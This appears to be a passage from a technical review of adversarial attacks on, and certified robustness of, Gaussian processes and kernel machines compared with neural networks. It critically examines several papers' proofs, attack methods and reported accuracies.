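*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) gives the bracketed term for several classes as a k × nk matrix, where k is the number of classes and n is the number of training images. Each entry is the gradient of one kernel value with respect to the attacked image, multiplied by the perturbation. An attacker can run FGSM or PGD using the gradient of the kernel prediction.

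Because the formula contains no trained weights, an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can compute the perturbation without training a network or querying the target. The infinite network serves as a surrogate for the finite one. The attack should work best against very wide networks, whose tangent kernel barely changes during training, and less well against narrower ones that learn their own features.

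The tangent kernel would also allow a cleaner comparison than Waegemans's. If the finite network is trained to convergence on the square loss, it and its infinite-width version share the same layers, loss and training method, so width is the main remaining difference. Running PGD on each version and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the other would show whether either one's apparent robustness came only from gradient masking.

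## Proved limits on what an attacker can do to a Gaussian-process classifier

Waegemans's FGSM results are not enough to rank his classifiers, because a stronger attack may still succeed where FGSM failed. A proof that no change within the budget alters an input's label rules out every attack on that input within the budget, whether or not the classifier masks its gradient. True robust accuracy is at least the share of inputs with such a proof and at most the share that survive an attack.

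Gaussian processes are well suited to such proofs because their mean and variance have explicit formulas. It is hard, though, to find bounds that are tight enough to be useful and quick enough to compute.

### A bound from the norm of the score

A kernel machine's score is an inner product in the kernel's feature space, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so for any kernel with K(x, x) = 1,

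|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2K(x, x′)).

The square root is the distance between the two inputs in feature space. The norm ‖f‖ comes directly from the weights:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If the right-hand side of the first formula is smaller than |f(x)|, the score can't change sign between x and x′. For a Gaussian kernel, this certifies every change with an L2 length below

r = σ · √(−2 log(1 − f(x)²/(2‖f‖²))).

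The same bound applies to the posterior mean of a Gaussian process.

The earlier two-centre classifier, f(x) = K(x, 0) − K(x, 4), has its boundary at 2, so an input at 1.5 is 0.5 away from it. With σ = 2, the score at that input is 0.297 and the norm is 1.315, which gives a certified radius of about 0.455, or about 91% of the true distance.

With σ = 0.1 the boundary is in the same place, but the score at 1.5 is about 10⁻⁴⁹ while the norm is 1.41, so the certified radius falls to about 10⁻⁵⁰, too small to be useful. FGSM in 32-bit arithmetic also fails on this input, finding no adversarial example at any budget. Neither method therefore shows that the true distance to the boundary is 0.5.

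The bound is weak here because it allows for the steepest slope that a function of this norm could have anywhere, while the actual score is nearly flat around 1.5. The logarithmic score log P − log N, which gets round underflow in an attack, also gives a better proof. For a Gaussian kernel, its gradient is the difference between two averages of training examples, divided by σ². That difference can't be longer than D, the largest distance between a positively and a negatively weighted example. The label is therefore safe within a radius of

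σ² · |log P − log N| / D.

In the two-centre example, the logarithmic score at 1.5 is 2/σ² and D is 4, so the radius is exactly 0.5 for every σ. Now suppose an MNIST digit is at distance 6 from its nearest training image and 9 from the nearest image of the other class, and these two images have equal weights and dominate P and N. The logarithmic score is then 22.5/σ². No two MNIST digits can be more than 28 apart, so D is at most 28 and the certified radius is at least 0.8. At σ = 1, the norm bound would give a radius of only about 10⁻⁸, even if those two images were the whole training set.

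### Changing a few inputs by any amount

*Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2023) considers a different attacker, who can change only a few inputs but can set them to any permitted value, roughly like someone who puts stickers on a road sign. The attacker must also turn a confident classification into a confident wrong one. Smith and colleagues reason that a self-driving car should stop anyway if it is only 55% sure that a light is green, so the dangerous error is going from 99% confidence in red to 99% confidence in green.

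Confidence is defined relative to the training data, so an attack has to move the latent mean from the lowest 5% of its training values to the highest 5%, or the reverse. Under a fixed threshold such as 95% probability, a classifier would appear robust if its scores were all so close to zero that it was never confident about anything.

Their algorithm limits how far one input can raise the latent mean, starting from any point in the input space:

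1. Cut the range of that input into slices.
2. For each training example and each slice, find the most that the term αᵢK(x, xᵢ) can rise as the input moves through the slice. The movement may cross the whole slice, or start or stop inside it.
3. Add up these rises along every possible sequence of slices. A Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per input, so each total is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels in the remaining inputs.
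4. Find an upper limit on that sum over all values of the remaining inputs.

Because the limit holds from any starting point, the limits for several inputs can be added. If the n largest limits add up to less than the gap between the two confidence thresholds, the attacker must change at least n + 1 inputs. In a three-dimensional test problem, the gap was 3.97 and the limit for two inputs was 3.94, so an attacker needed to change all three. A million random changes to two inputs covered at most 3.49 of that gap.

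The proof gets weaker as the training set grows because it adds up a worst case for each example. Smith and colleagues therefore replaced the training data with a few inducing points. On 8 × 8 images of the digits 3 and 5, a classifier with two inducing points was 78% accurate, and an attacker provably had to change at least three pixels. With five inducing points, accuracy rose above 90%, but the guarantee fell to two pixels. The original classifier, which uses all the training data, has no such guarantee.

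The table gives the smallest number of changed inputs that the proof leaves possible, with logistic regression for comparison:

| Problem | Inputs used | Gaussian process | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5, 8 × 8 pixels | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Banknote forgery | 4 | 2, at some length scales | 1 |
| Credit approval | 14 | 2 | less robust |
| Spam | 57 | 1 | 1 |

On the digits, the Gaussian process was over 80% accurate and logistic regression about 70%. But the paper also reports 84.5% for logistic regression on what appears to be the same task, so the gap may depend on the regularisation or the sample. On spam, the guarantee is no use for either classifier, because it does not rule out a successful attack that changes a single input.

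The largest guarantees were for a classifier with four inducing points on full-size images of 0s and 1s. With a length scale of 10, it made no errors on the test digits, and an attacker had to change at least 76 pixels. With length scales of 2.2, 21.5 and 46.4, the guaranteed minimums were 15, 44 and 58 pixels. A 0 and a 1 have few pixels in common, and attacking logistic regression on smaller images of the same digits also required many changes.

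Smith and colleagues proved that an attacker must change at least three pixels to make another classifier of 0s and 1s confidently misclassify a digit, and they also ran an attack on it. The usual method, which sets the pixel with the largest gradient to its extreme value, often moved the digit away from the training data, where the mean returns to zero. They instead searched each pixel's whole range and found confident misclassifications with five changed pixels, so the minimum is three, four or five.

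None of these guarantees covers the L∞ attacks used elsewhere. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 8/255 exceeds a limit of 75 changed pixels, even though each change is small. An attacker who needs only a wrong label, even with low confidence, may also succeed by changing fewer pixels than the limit.

### Searching a whole region

Blaas and colleagues start from a particular test input and a box around it, in which each selected input can move by up to γ. They compute the lowest and highest probability that a two-class Gaussian process gives to a class anywhere in the box. If the lowest probability of the predicted class is above one half, the box contains no adversarial example. Their method, branch and bound, finds the minimum as follows:

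1. Compute limits on the posterior mean and variance over the box. Straight-line bounds on each kernel similarity make this an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.
2. Turn these limits into a lower limit on the probability. If the classifier uses the cumulative normal curve and the mean stays positive, the limit is Φ(μ_low/√(1 + v_high)).
3. Evaluate the classifier at a few points in the box. The lowest probability found is an upper limit on the minimum.
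4. If the two limits are further apart than a chosen tolerance, cut the box in two and repeat the steps on whichever remaining box has the lowest lower limit.
5. Stop when the limits agree to within the tolerance.

Blaas and colleagues prove that the process always ends. It also gives valid limits if someone stops it early.

The two-centre classifier with σ = 2 shows why cutting the box helps. With a starting point of −1 and a budget of 2.9, the box runs from −3.9 to 1.9, just short of the boundary. Over the whole box, K(x, 0) is at least 0.149 and K(x, 4) is at most 0.576, so the score is at least −0.427. This bound is too low to prove the label safe because it combines extremes that occur at opposite ends of the box. Cutting the box at −1 raises the lower bound to 0.105 in the left half and 0.061 in the right half, which proves the label safe throughout. With a budget of 3.5, at which PGD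 went left and failed, evaluating the score at the right end of the box, 2.5, immediately finds an adversarial example.

Blaas and colleagues found the same failure in trained Gaussian processes. They compared branch and bound with FGSM on four inputs: one from a synthetic two-dimensional problem, one email and two MNIST digits. FGSM missed adversarial examples for the synthetic input and both digits, even when γ was large enough to let the selected pixels take any value. At the synthetic input, the gradient pointed away from the boundary. Changing three selected pixels was enough to change the label of one digit, a 3. FGSM worked on the email, where the classifier was nearly linear.

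The search is too slow to use on more than a few pixels. Blaas and colleagues timed it on a laptop, using 14 × 14 images of the digits 3 and 8. With γ = 0.25, the average time per image grew from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. With γ = 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Cutting a box once along each of the 196 pixels would produce about 10⁵⁹ smaller boxes.

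### Does a more accurate posterior make the classifier more robust?

Blaas and colleagues also used the method to compare the Laplace approximation with expectation propagation. For 50 test inputs from each dataset, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest probability in the box. This difference was about five times smaller with expectation propagation on the synthetic data and on MNIST, where they changed only the most influential patch of each digit. On spam the two were closer. Expectation propagation was also the more accurate approximation, judged by its distance from the posterior that slow, careful sampling produced:

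| Dataset | Distance, Laplace | Distance, expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the classifier more robust. The pattern is consistent, and the difference is smallest on the dataset where the approximations were most alike, but there are only three datasets. The measure also tracks changes in probability rather than changes in label. If an attack lowers the latent mean by 1 at zero variance, the probability falls by 0.34 when the mean starts at 1 and by 0.001 when it starts at 4. A classifier can therefore score well by being very confident, or by staying close to 50% everywhere, even if its labels are no harder to change. The share of inputs whose label an attack provably can't change would have been a better test.

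*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the logistic function, to kernels other than the Gaussian and to regression, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST. There, FGSM found an adversarial example but underestimated how far the probability could fall. Regression is much faster because it needs only the limits on the mean, and limits on the variance take far more computation. By the paper's formula, a classifier with 1,000 training images of 196 pixels each requires an optimisation over about 198,000 variables for each box.

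Much of that computation is unnecessary for two-class labels, which depend only on the sign of the mean. The limits on the mean are quick to compute and are enough to prove that the label can't change, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially.

Patanè and colleagues examined sparse Gaussian processes with 100 to 500 inducing points. In two of three approximation methods, using more training images generally made the probabilities more stable, except where numerical problems required adding artificial noise. In the third, more images made the probabilities slightly less stable on MNIST and had little effect on Fashion-MNIST. The number of inducing points had much less effect. Smith and colleagues had found stronger guarantees with fewer inducing points, but they used far fewer than Patanè and colleagues did, and their guarantees improved partly because the bounds in the proof became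 tighter. Branch and bound converges to the true range of probabilities, so its results avoid that effect.

### Bounding the probability of a successful attack

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid searching altogether by using only two training examples. Their classifier fits a Gaussian process to labels of −1 and +1, draws a random value from the posterior at the input, and returns its sign. Let x₁ be a positive training example, x₂ the most similar negative one, and x* an altered version of x₁. If these were the only two training examples, the posterior mean at x* would be

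μ = (K(x₁, x*) − K(x₂, x*)) / (K(x₁, x₁) − K(x₁, x₂)),

and a similar formula gives the variance v. The probability of the wrong label is then Φ(−μ/√v), which is below ½ exp(−μ²/2v). The theorem takes the x* that is closest to x₂ and claims that no other x* equally similar to x₁ has a wrong-label probability above this limit, even when the training set contains many more examples.

Maeshima and Otsuka prove that more data can only reduce the variance. For the mean, they assume that the full training set gives nearly the same value as the two examples, and that this value is positive at every x* under consideration. The second assumption rules out adversarial examples at these points for a classifier that uses the sign of the mean. The theorem therefore limits only how often the random draw is negative.

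The proof also has a gap, because one step requires x* to be less similar to x₁ than x₂ is, and the theorem doesn't state this condition. With a Gaussian kernel, the altered input would have to be further from the original than the nearest example of the other class is, which excludes the small changes that matter. Without the condition, the theorem can fail. For example, with two training examples at distance 1, a Gaussian kernel with length scale 2 and K(x, x) = 25, and a change of length 0.25, moving x₁ directly towards x₂ gives a supposed maximum probability of 0.4%, but moving it the same distance at right angles to that direction gives 5.5%.

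The step does hold for the much shorter length scales that Maeshima and Otsuka tested. They used pairs of ImageNet classes with 500 images each and moved every image of one class by 10 in L2 towards the nearest image of the other, which was 89.7 away on average. The computed bound usually exceeded the actual probability, and they attribute the exceptions to the influence of other training images.

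A bound can hold in this experiment and still offer little protection. For an image at the average distance, the formula gives a probability of error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin, at the shorter length scale (2.2) and 33% to 45% at the longer one (5). Both length scales are well below 10, so a change of 10 had already moved the prediction most of the way back to the prior. The experiment also covered only one direction of movement, with no search for the worst one.

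### From pixels to the features of a deep hybrid

These proofs cover only two or three classes, and are limited to either digits with a handful of inducing points or a few pixels at a time. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025), in its discussion of Gaussian processes, still describes guarantees against adversarial changes as relatively underexplored. More methods exist for neural networks, but Patanè and colleagues list several that can't be applied directly to a Gaussian process because they require a fixed set of weights, and a Gaussian process's formula grows with the training data.

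Randomised smoothing, which Maeshima and Otsuka discuss, works with any classifier. It classifies many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning label has probability p, no L2 change smaller than s · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.58. The running time depends on the number of noisy copies and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of pixels, as it can with branch and bound. However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and sampling leaves a small chance that the estimate of p is too high.

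Smoothing would also work on a GPDNN, because it treats the convolutional network and the Gaussian process as one classifier. The other proofs would apply only to the Gaussian-process layer, whose inputs are features. Suppose that such a proof guarantees the label while the features h(x) move by less than ρ. To get a guarantee in pixels, one also needs a number L such that

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

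for every permitted change. The label is then safe for pixel changes shorter than ρ/L. Without a finite L, even a perfect analysis of the last layer allows a tiny change in pixels to carry the features outside the protected region.

Even when L is known, it can be too large to give a useful guarantee. For ten SNGP layers, L is about 800. The feature radius of 0.455 from the two-centre example then guarantees protection only against image changes of size up to 0.0006, which is smaller than changing a single pixel by one grey level. Bradshaw and colleagues did not bound L for their network.

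Guarantees about the number of changed features don't carry over to pixels either. If the Gaussian process provably withstands changes to any two of its 100 features, an attacker may still change its classification by altering one pixel, because one pixel can affect all 100. Smith and colleagues suggest that their method might extend easily to several layers of Gaussian processes, but they did not test this. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also seeks guarantees through a network's features, using a classifier that would be optimal if the features followed a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

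Branch and bound could in principle handle the whole hybrid. One would first compute a box containing every feature vector that the permitted pixel changes can produce, then search it with the method of Blaas and colleagues. Any resulting guarantee would hold for those pixel changes. But the box would also contain many feature vectors that no permitted image produces, and cutting it into smaller boxes would not remove them. To exclude them, the search would have to divide the pixel region instead, which has many more dimensions.

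## Kernel machines against neural networks in the 2026 comparison

Proofs of robustness so far work only on small problems, so comparisons over whole test sets still depend on attacks. Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest one, on eight datasets, and concluded that kernel machines are "natively more robust than neural networks", meaning without adversarial training. Their tables support this at nearly every attack budget for clothing images, but mostly at large budgets for handwriting.

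### Models, tuning and attacks

The main experiments use three datasets of 28 × 28 greyscale images, each with ten classes: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). The kernel machines are kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and SVMs, each with a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. Yadav and colleagues also tested random-feature classifiers, which the next section covers, and recursive feature machines, which adjust their kernel during training. The neural networks are fully connected networks with at most 256 units per layer and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues tested both with and without adversarial training. They used a much larger convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10, as an extra check.

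For each kind of model, the 2026 comparison used the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation images and attacked only the resulting model. This rule prevents choosing a model because an attack happened to fail on it. But kernels with almost the same clean accuracy can behave very differently under attack, as Han and Rubinstein's SVMs did. A fraction of a percentage point in validation accuracy can therefore determine which robust accuracy a study reports.

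The white-box attacks were PGD, with 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget, and AutoPGD, which adapts its step size. Both maximised the softmax (cross-entropy) loss, and the main results give the lower of the two accuracies. For the ten-class models, L∞ budgets went up to 55/255 and L2 budgets up to 6. Yadav and colleagues also attacked a separate two-class model for each of the 45 pairs of classes in each dataset, with L∞ budgets up to 20/255 and L2 budgets up to 8.

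### Robust accuracy and clean accuracy

These are accuracies under PGD, in per cent, for ordinarily trained models:

| Classifier | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
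| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines are much more robust than the neural networks. Laplacian ridge regression has about the same clean accuracy as LeNet, but its accuracy is 39 points higher under attack at 8/255.

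On KMNIST, both networks outperform every kernel machine in the table at 8/255. At 12/255, WideResNet leads with 84.2%, followed by Laplacian ridge regression with 82.5% and LeNet with 80.2%. All three Laplacian machines outperform both networks only at 20/255. A similar reversal occurs on QMNIST, where WideResNet leads Laplacian ridge regression by 96.7% to 95.1% at 12/255 but trails it by 75.9% to 89.6% at 20/255.

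Yadav and colleagues say that the robustness of kernel machines "degrades more gracefully", and the Laplacian machines do lose accuracy more slowly than the networks as the budget grows. They also claim that SVMs with either kernel outperform LeNet, but in their own KMNIST results the Gaussian SVM is behind LeNet at every budget up to 40/255.

Logistic regression had the best robust accuracies at large budgets on all three datasets, but its clean accuracy was somewhat lower than LeNet's. With a Gaussian kernel, it correctly classified 87.0% of the unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, 3.6 points less than LeNet, and 97.5% of the QMNIST images, compared with LeNet's 98.9%. On pairs of classes, its clean accuracy was usually close to the networks', and its lead in robust accuracy could be much larger. For T-shirts against bags, the robust accuracy of Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points higher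 than the fully connected network's at a budget of 20/255.

### An outlier on KMNIST

The most striking numbers in the comparison are for KMNIST at ε = 40/255, an L2 change of up to 4.4. The paper's text gives these accuracies:

- Gaussian logistic regression: 73.4%
- LeNet, adversarially trained: 28.0%
- Fully connected network, adversarially trained: 20.1%
- Gaussian SVM: 16.2%
- Gaussian ridge regression: 12.5%

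The SVM figure of 16.2% conflicts with the 3.9% in the paper's table of PGD results. Since the main results report the lower accuracy under two attacks, the figure in the text should be at most 3.9%. The 16.2% may come from an SVM with other settings, or it may be a mistake. The difference matters because an SVM clearly beats the ordinary LeNet at 16.2% but not at 3.9%.

The comparison also puts the adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage. Yadav and colleagues trained them on KMNIST with a budget of 16/255, then tested them at 40/255. Nandy and colleagues' augmented network, trained on PGD examples, kept 88.4% accuracy on MNIST under an adaptive attack at 0.3, or about 77/255. MNIST contains digits rather than Japanese characters, so the two results are not directly comparable, but results from small networks trained at 16/255 are weak evidence of how well adversarial training can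 do at 40/255.

The 73.4% for logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel is far above the figures for the other kernel machines and the networks. Changing only the kernel to Laplacian lowers it to 12.5%, and the SVM with a Gaussian kernel is lower still. A figure as high as 73.4% isn't impossible, since the attacker needed an L∞ budget of 0.5, about three times 40/255, against the earlier two-example classifier with black and white pixels.

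Logistic training could also produce a more robust model than the other losses do. The update rule that Yadav and colleagues describe starts with all weights at zero, so every class has a probability of 10%. The first step gives each training image in the batch a weight proportional to 0.9 for its own class and −0.1 for each of the others. The model then classifies an input by a vote of these training images, in which similar images count more and no image has an unusual weight. If training stops early, the final classifier may still resemble this vote. It would then blur fine distinctions between classes, which would explain the lower clean accuracy, and it would have no large weights for an attacker to exploit. The paper doesn't report the weights, so this is a guess, and the model may instead appear robust because the attack failed.

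### Recursive feature machines

A fixed kernel gives every pixel the same importance. A recursive feature machine learns which pixels, and which combinations of them, to weight more heavily. It replaces the distance ‖x − z‖ with

√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)),

where M is a matrix that starts as the identity. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression with the current M.
2. Set M to the average over the training images of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where ∇f holds the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixels.

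The new M gives a large weight to directions in which the scores change steeply and a small weight to directions that barely affect them. Yadav and colleagues tuned the number of repetitions, trying up to five.

The effect is clearest on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a Gaussian kernel machine before and after it learned M:

| ε | Fixed kernel | Recursive feature machine |
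|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Feature learning added 20 points of clean accuracy, but the advantage was gone by a perturbation budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy fell for Laplacian machines too as the number of repetitions grew. Plain ridge regression was more robust than ridge regression with feature learning on KMNIST and QMNIST at all budgets, and the two were close on Fashion-MNIST. On pairs of classes, recursive feature machines still nearly always beat the fully connected network.

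Yadav and colleagues don't explain why learning features costs robustness, but a two-example classifier suggests a reason. Let M be diagonal with entries mᵢ, and let dᵢ be the difference between the stored examples a and b at pixel i. An attacker who starts at a reaches the boundary with an L∞ budget of

ε = Σ mᵢdᵢ² / (2 Σ mᵢ|dᵢ|),

provided that the pixels have room to move. This is half of a weighted average of the pixel differences. Suppose that a and b differ by 1 at one pixel and by 0.1 at nine others. With equal weights, the attacker needs a budget of 0.29. If training finds that the nine small differences distinguish the classes more reliably, and weights those pixels ten times as heavily, the necessary budget falls to 0.095. Faint but reliable differences help to classify clean images, and they are also the easiest for an attacker to erase.

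### Length scale, smoothness and ridge penalty

Yadav and colleagues varied three settings of kernel ridge regression and attacked each version with PGD. Shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian kernel machines more robust to strong attacks but less accurate on clean images. The Gaussian kernel showed no such steady trend, and its results depended more on the dataset. Within the Matérn family, smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

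Han and Rubinstein had found the same effect of length scale on Gaussian SVMs, but when they attacked the ratio of two scores, the results suggested that bad gradients caused much of it. Yadav and colleagues did not repeat their length-scale experiment with this kind of attack.

Bad gradients should be less of a problem with the Laplacian kernel. In the earlier example of an image at distance 6 from its own class and 9 from another, the gradient of a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 1 pushed the image away from its own class about four billion times as strongly as it pulled it towards the other. With a Laplacian kernel, the ratio is only 20. PGD on a Laplacian machine therefore has a better chance of moving towards another class, at least until the length scale gets very short.

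The SVHN results above come from a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 0.05. Unless the images were rescaled first, changing every value of an SVHN image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74 in L2, or 35 length scales. Gaussian similarities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic beyond about 14 length scales. The fixed kernel's 34.4% accuracy at 8/255 may therefore be too high, which would overstate how much feature learning reduces robustness.

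The ridge penalty λ had little effect until it was large. A large λ raised robust accuracy at the bigger budgets on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST and lowered clean accuracy, but it gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. This fits the idea that voting is robust, because as λ grows, the solution (K + λI)⁻¹Y approaches Y/λ, which gives every training image a weight of the same size for its own class.

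### The distance to the boundary for single images

A classifier can have higher robust accuracy because most images are a little harder to attack or because some are much harder. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest L∞ change needed to attack each image successfully. They repeatedly halved a range of attack budgets, keeping the half in which AutoPGD went from failing to succeeding. For each image, they then divided the estimate for Gaussian logistic regression by the estimate for another model.

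On all three datasets, the median image needed a larger change under logistic regression than under either adversarially trained network, and on KMNIST the change was nearly twice as large. Most images were also harder to attack under Laplacian ridge regression than under the fully connected network, and the adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust.

The Fashion-MNIST sample contained only the 388 images that every model had classified correctly. This makes the distances comparable but leaves out logistic regression's extra errors on clean images. The distances found by halving can also be too large when the attack fails. If AutoPGD finds no adversarial example for an image at a budget of 20/255 but one exists at 10/255, the method records a distance above 20/255. A median twice as large could therefore mean that the boundary is twice as far away or that the attack fails more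 often.

### Adversarial training with a gradient penalty

Adversarial training is harder for a kernel machine than for a network. The worst-case loss depends on the score at every point an attacker could reach, so the representer theorem no longer guarantees that the best function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. Yadav and colleagues replace the loss with a linear approximation,

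ℓ(f(x + δ)) ≈ ℓ(f(x)) + ℓ′(f(x)) · ∇f(x)·δ.

If each pixel can move by at most ε, the last term is at most ε·|ℓ′|·‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the two-class logistic loss |ℓ′| never exceeds 1, which leads to the problem

minimise Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

This is convex, so it has no false minima for the training to get stuck in. Its solution has the form

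f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∂K(x, xᵢ)/∂xᵢ.

Each training image now contributes both its similarity to the input and the slope of that similarity, with one extra weight per pixel. The method requires a kernel that is twice differentiable everywhere, so it can't use the Laplacian kernel, which has a kink.

With ten classes and 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the formula would have 471 million weights. Yadav and colleagues prove that, for the kernels they use, the problem before the last simplification has an optimal solution with only about 48 million weights, because the ten classes can share one direction βᵢ per image and differ only in how much they scale it. The set of functions with this form is not convex, so their algorithm, MARK, takes ordinary training steps and every epoch or two replaces the result with a nearby function of this form.

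MARK is slow to train, taking about 86,000 seconds, or 24 hours, for ten classes on one graphics processor. Ordinary kernel logistic regression took about 30 seconds, and adversarial training of LeNet took about 720. The two-class version of MARK took about 900 seconds on one pair of classes.

On KMNIST, the MARK classifier had 88.4% clean accuracy, 86.3% under PGD at 8/255, and 82.4% at 20/255. At 20/255 it was 13 points above Laplacian ridge regression, the best of the ordinarily trained models in the table. But if ordinary Gaussian logistic regression really keeps 73.4% at 40/255, MARK's lead over it there is at most nine points, because MARK's accuracy should be no higher at 40/255 than at 20/255.

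The penalty controls the slope only at the training images. The Gaussian similarity to a training image has zero slope at that image, so the linear approximation misses how the similarity falls farther away. On KMNIST the length scale was 2 and the training budget was 16/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.76. A change of that size lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.68, although the linear approximation predicts no change. A small slope at the data also gives gradient attacks a poor start. Showing that a classifier trained this way is robust therefore requires stronger attacks than usual.

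Other methods avoid the difficulty by perturbing the image's representation in the kernel's feature space instead of its pixels. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) compute the worst such perturbation exactly, which makes training efficient. An older project, *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, also aimed to add protection without more computation than ordinary training. Yadav and colleagues object that earlier feature-space methods are often too conservative.

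### Larger networks, photographs and tabular data

To address the possible objection that their networks are too small, Yadav and colleagues tested WideResNet. It lost accuracy faster than LeNet on all three datasets, and they conclude that their results carry over to larger networks. WideResNet is worse than LeNet at 20/255 and above, but on KMNIST and QMNIST it is better than both LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression up to 12/255. Yadav and colleagues also trained WideResNet only on clean images, while the best robust networks are both large and adversarially trained.

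The kernel machines' advantage shrinks on photographs. For SVHN, the paper reports that Laplacian ridge regression matched the fully connected network and that the Gaussian recursive feature machine beat both. The CIFAR-10 comparison covers only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet roughly matched the kernel machines under L2 attacks and apparently beat them under L∞ attacks. This contradicts the paper's summary that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

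Adversarially trained networks do far better on the full ten-class problem. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. It is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The runner-up, MeanSparse, had 75.28% robust accuracy under the standard evaluation, but an attack adapted to its added component lowered that to 73.10%. The kernel machines have no comparable ten-class CIFAR-10 result. The closest is the fixed Gaussian kernel on SVHN, with 62.6% clean accuracy and 34.4% robust accuracy at 8/255.

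Robust networks also lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones and found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures matched directly. Gaussian logistic regression was only 3.6 points less accurate than LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, but that dataset is much easier than CIFAR-10.

For data in tables, Yadav and colleagues used an attack called CaFA, which alters a record and then repairs it so that it satisfies rules learned from the data. The datasets describe phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and adults' incomes. These are the accuracies after the repair, in per cent:

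| Dataset and ε | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| Phishing, 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing, 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| Bank Marketing, 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| Adult, 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| Adult, 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

The paper counts the first two datasets as wins for kernel machines and the third as a clear loss, which is not yet explained. On Phishing, only the recursive feature machine is clearly ahead, even though feature learning usually reduces robustness. On Bank Marketing, that machine trails the network at the smaller budget. The accuracies also leave out records that break the rules, so they may cover different records for different classifiers.

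### Objections and replies

All the white-box attacks on images used the softmax loss. For ridge regression this is an awkward choice. Suppose that the training targets were 0 and 1 and that an image gets a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other nine. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of only 23% and each wrong class 8.5%. The gradient of the loss is

−0.77∇f_y + 0.085 Σⱼ≠ᵧ ∇fⱼ,

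so lowering the correct score counts nine times as much as raising any particular wrong one. For a kernel machine, the easiest way to lower the correct score is often to move away from all the data. A margin loss would put equal weight on the correct class and its closest rival. Tramèr and colleagues gained more than 17 percentage points against class centres by aiming at one wrong class at a time.

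Yadav and colleagues call their AutoPGD attack the standard in RobustBench, but the benchmark uses the full AutoAttack package, of which AutoPGD is only one component. The benchmark also accepts adaptive attacks, according to the paper *RobustBench*.

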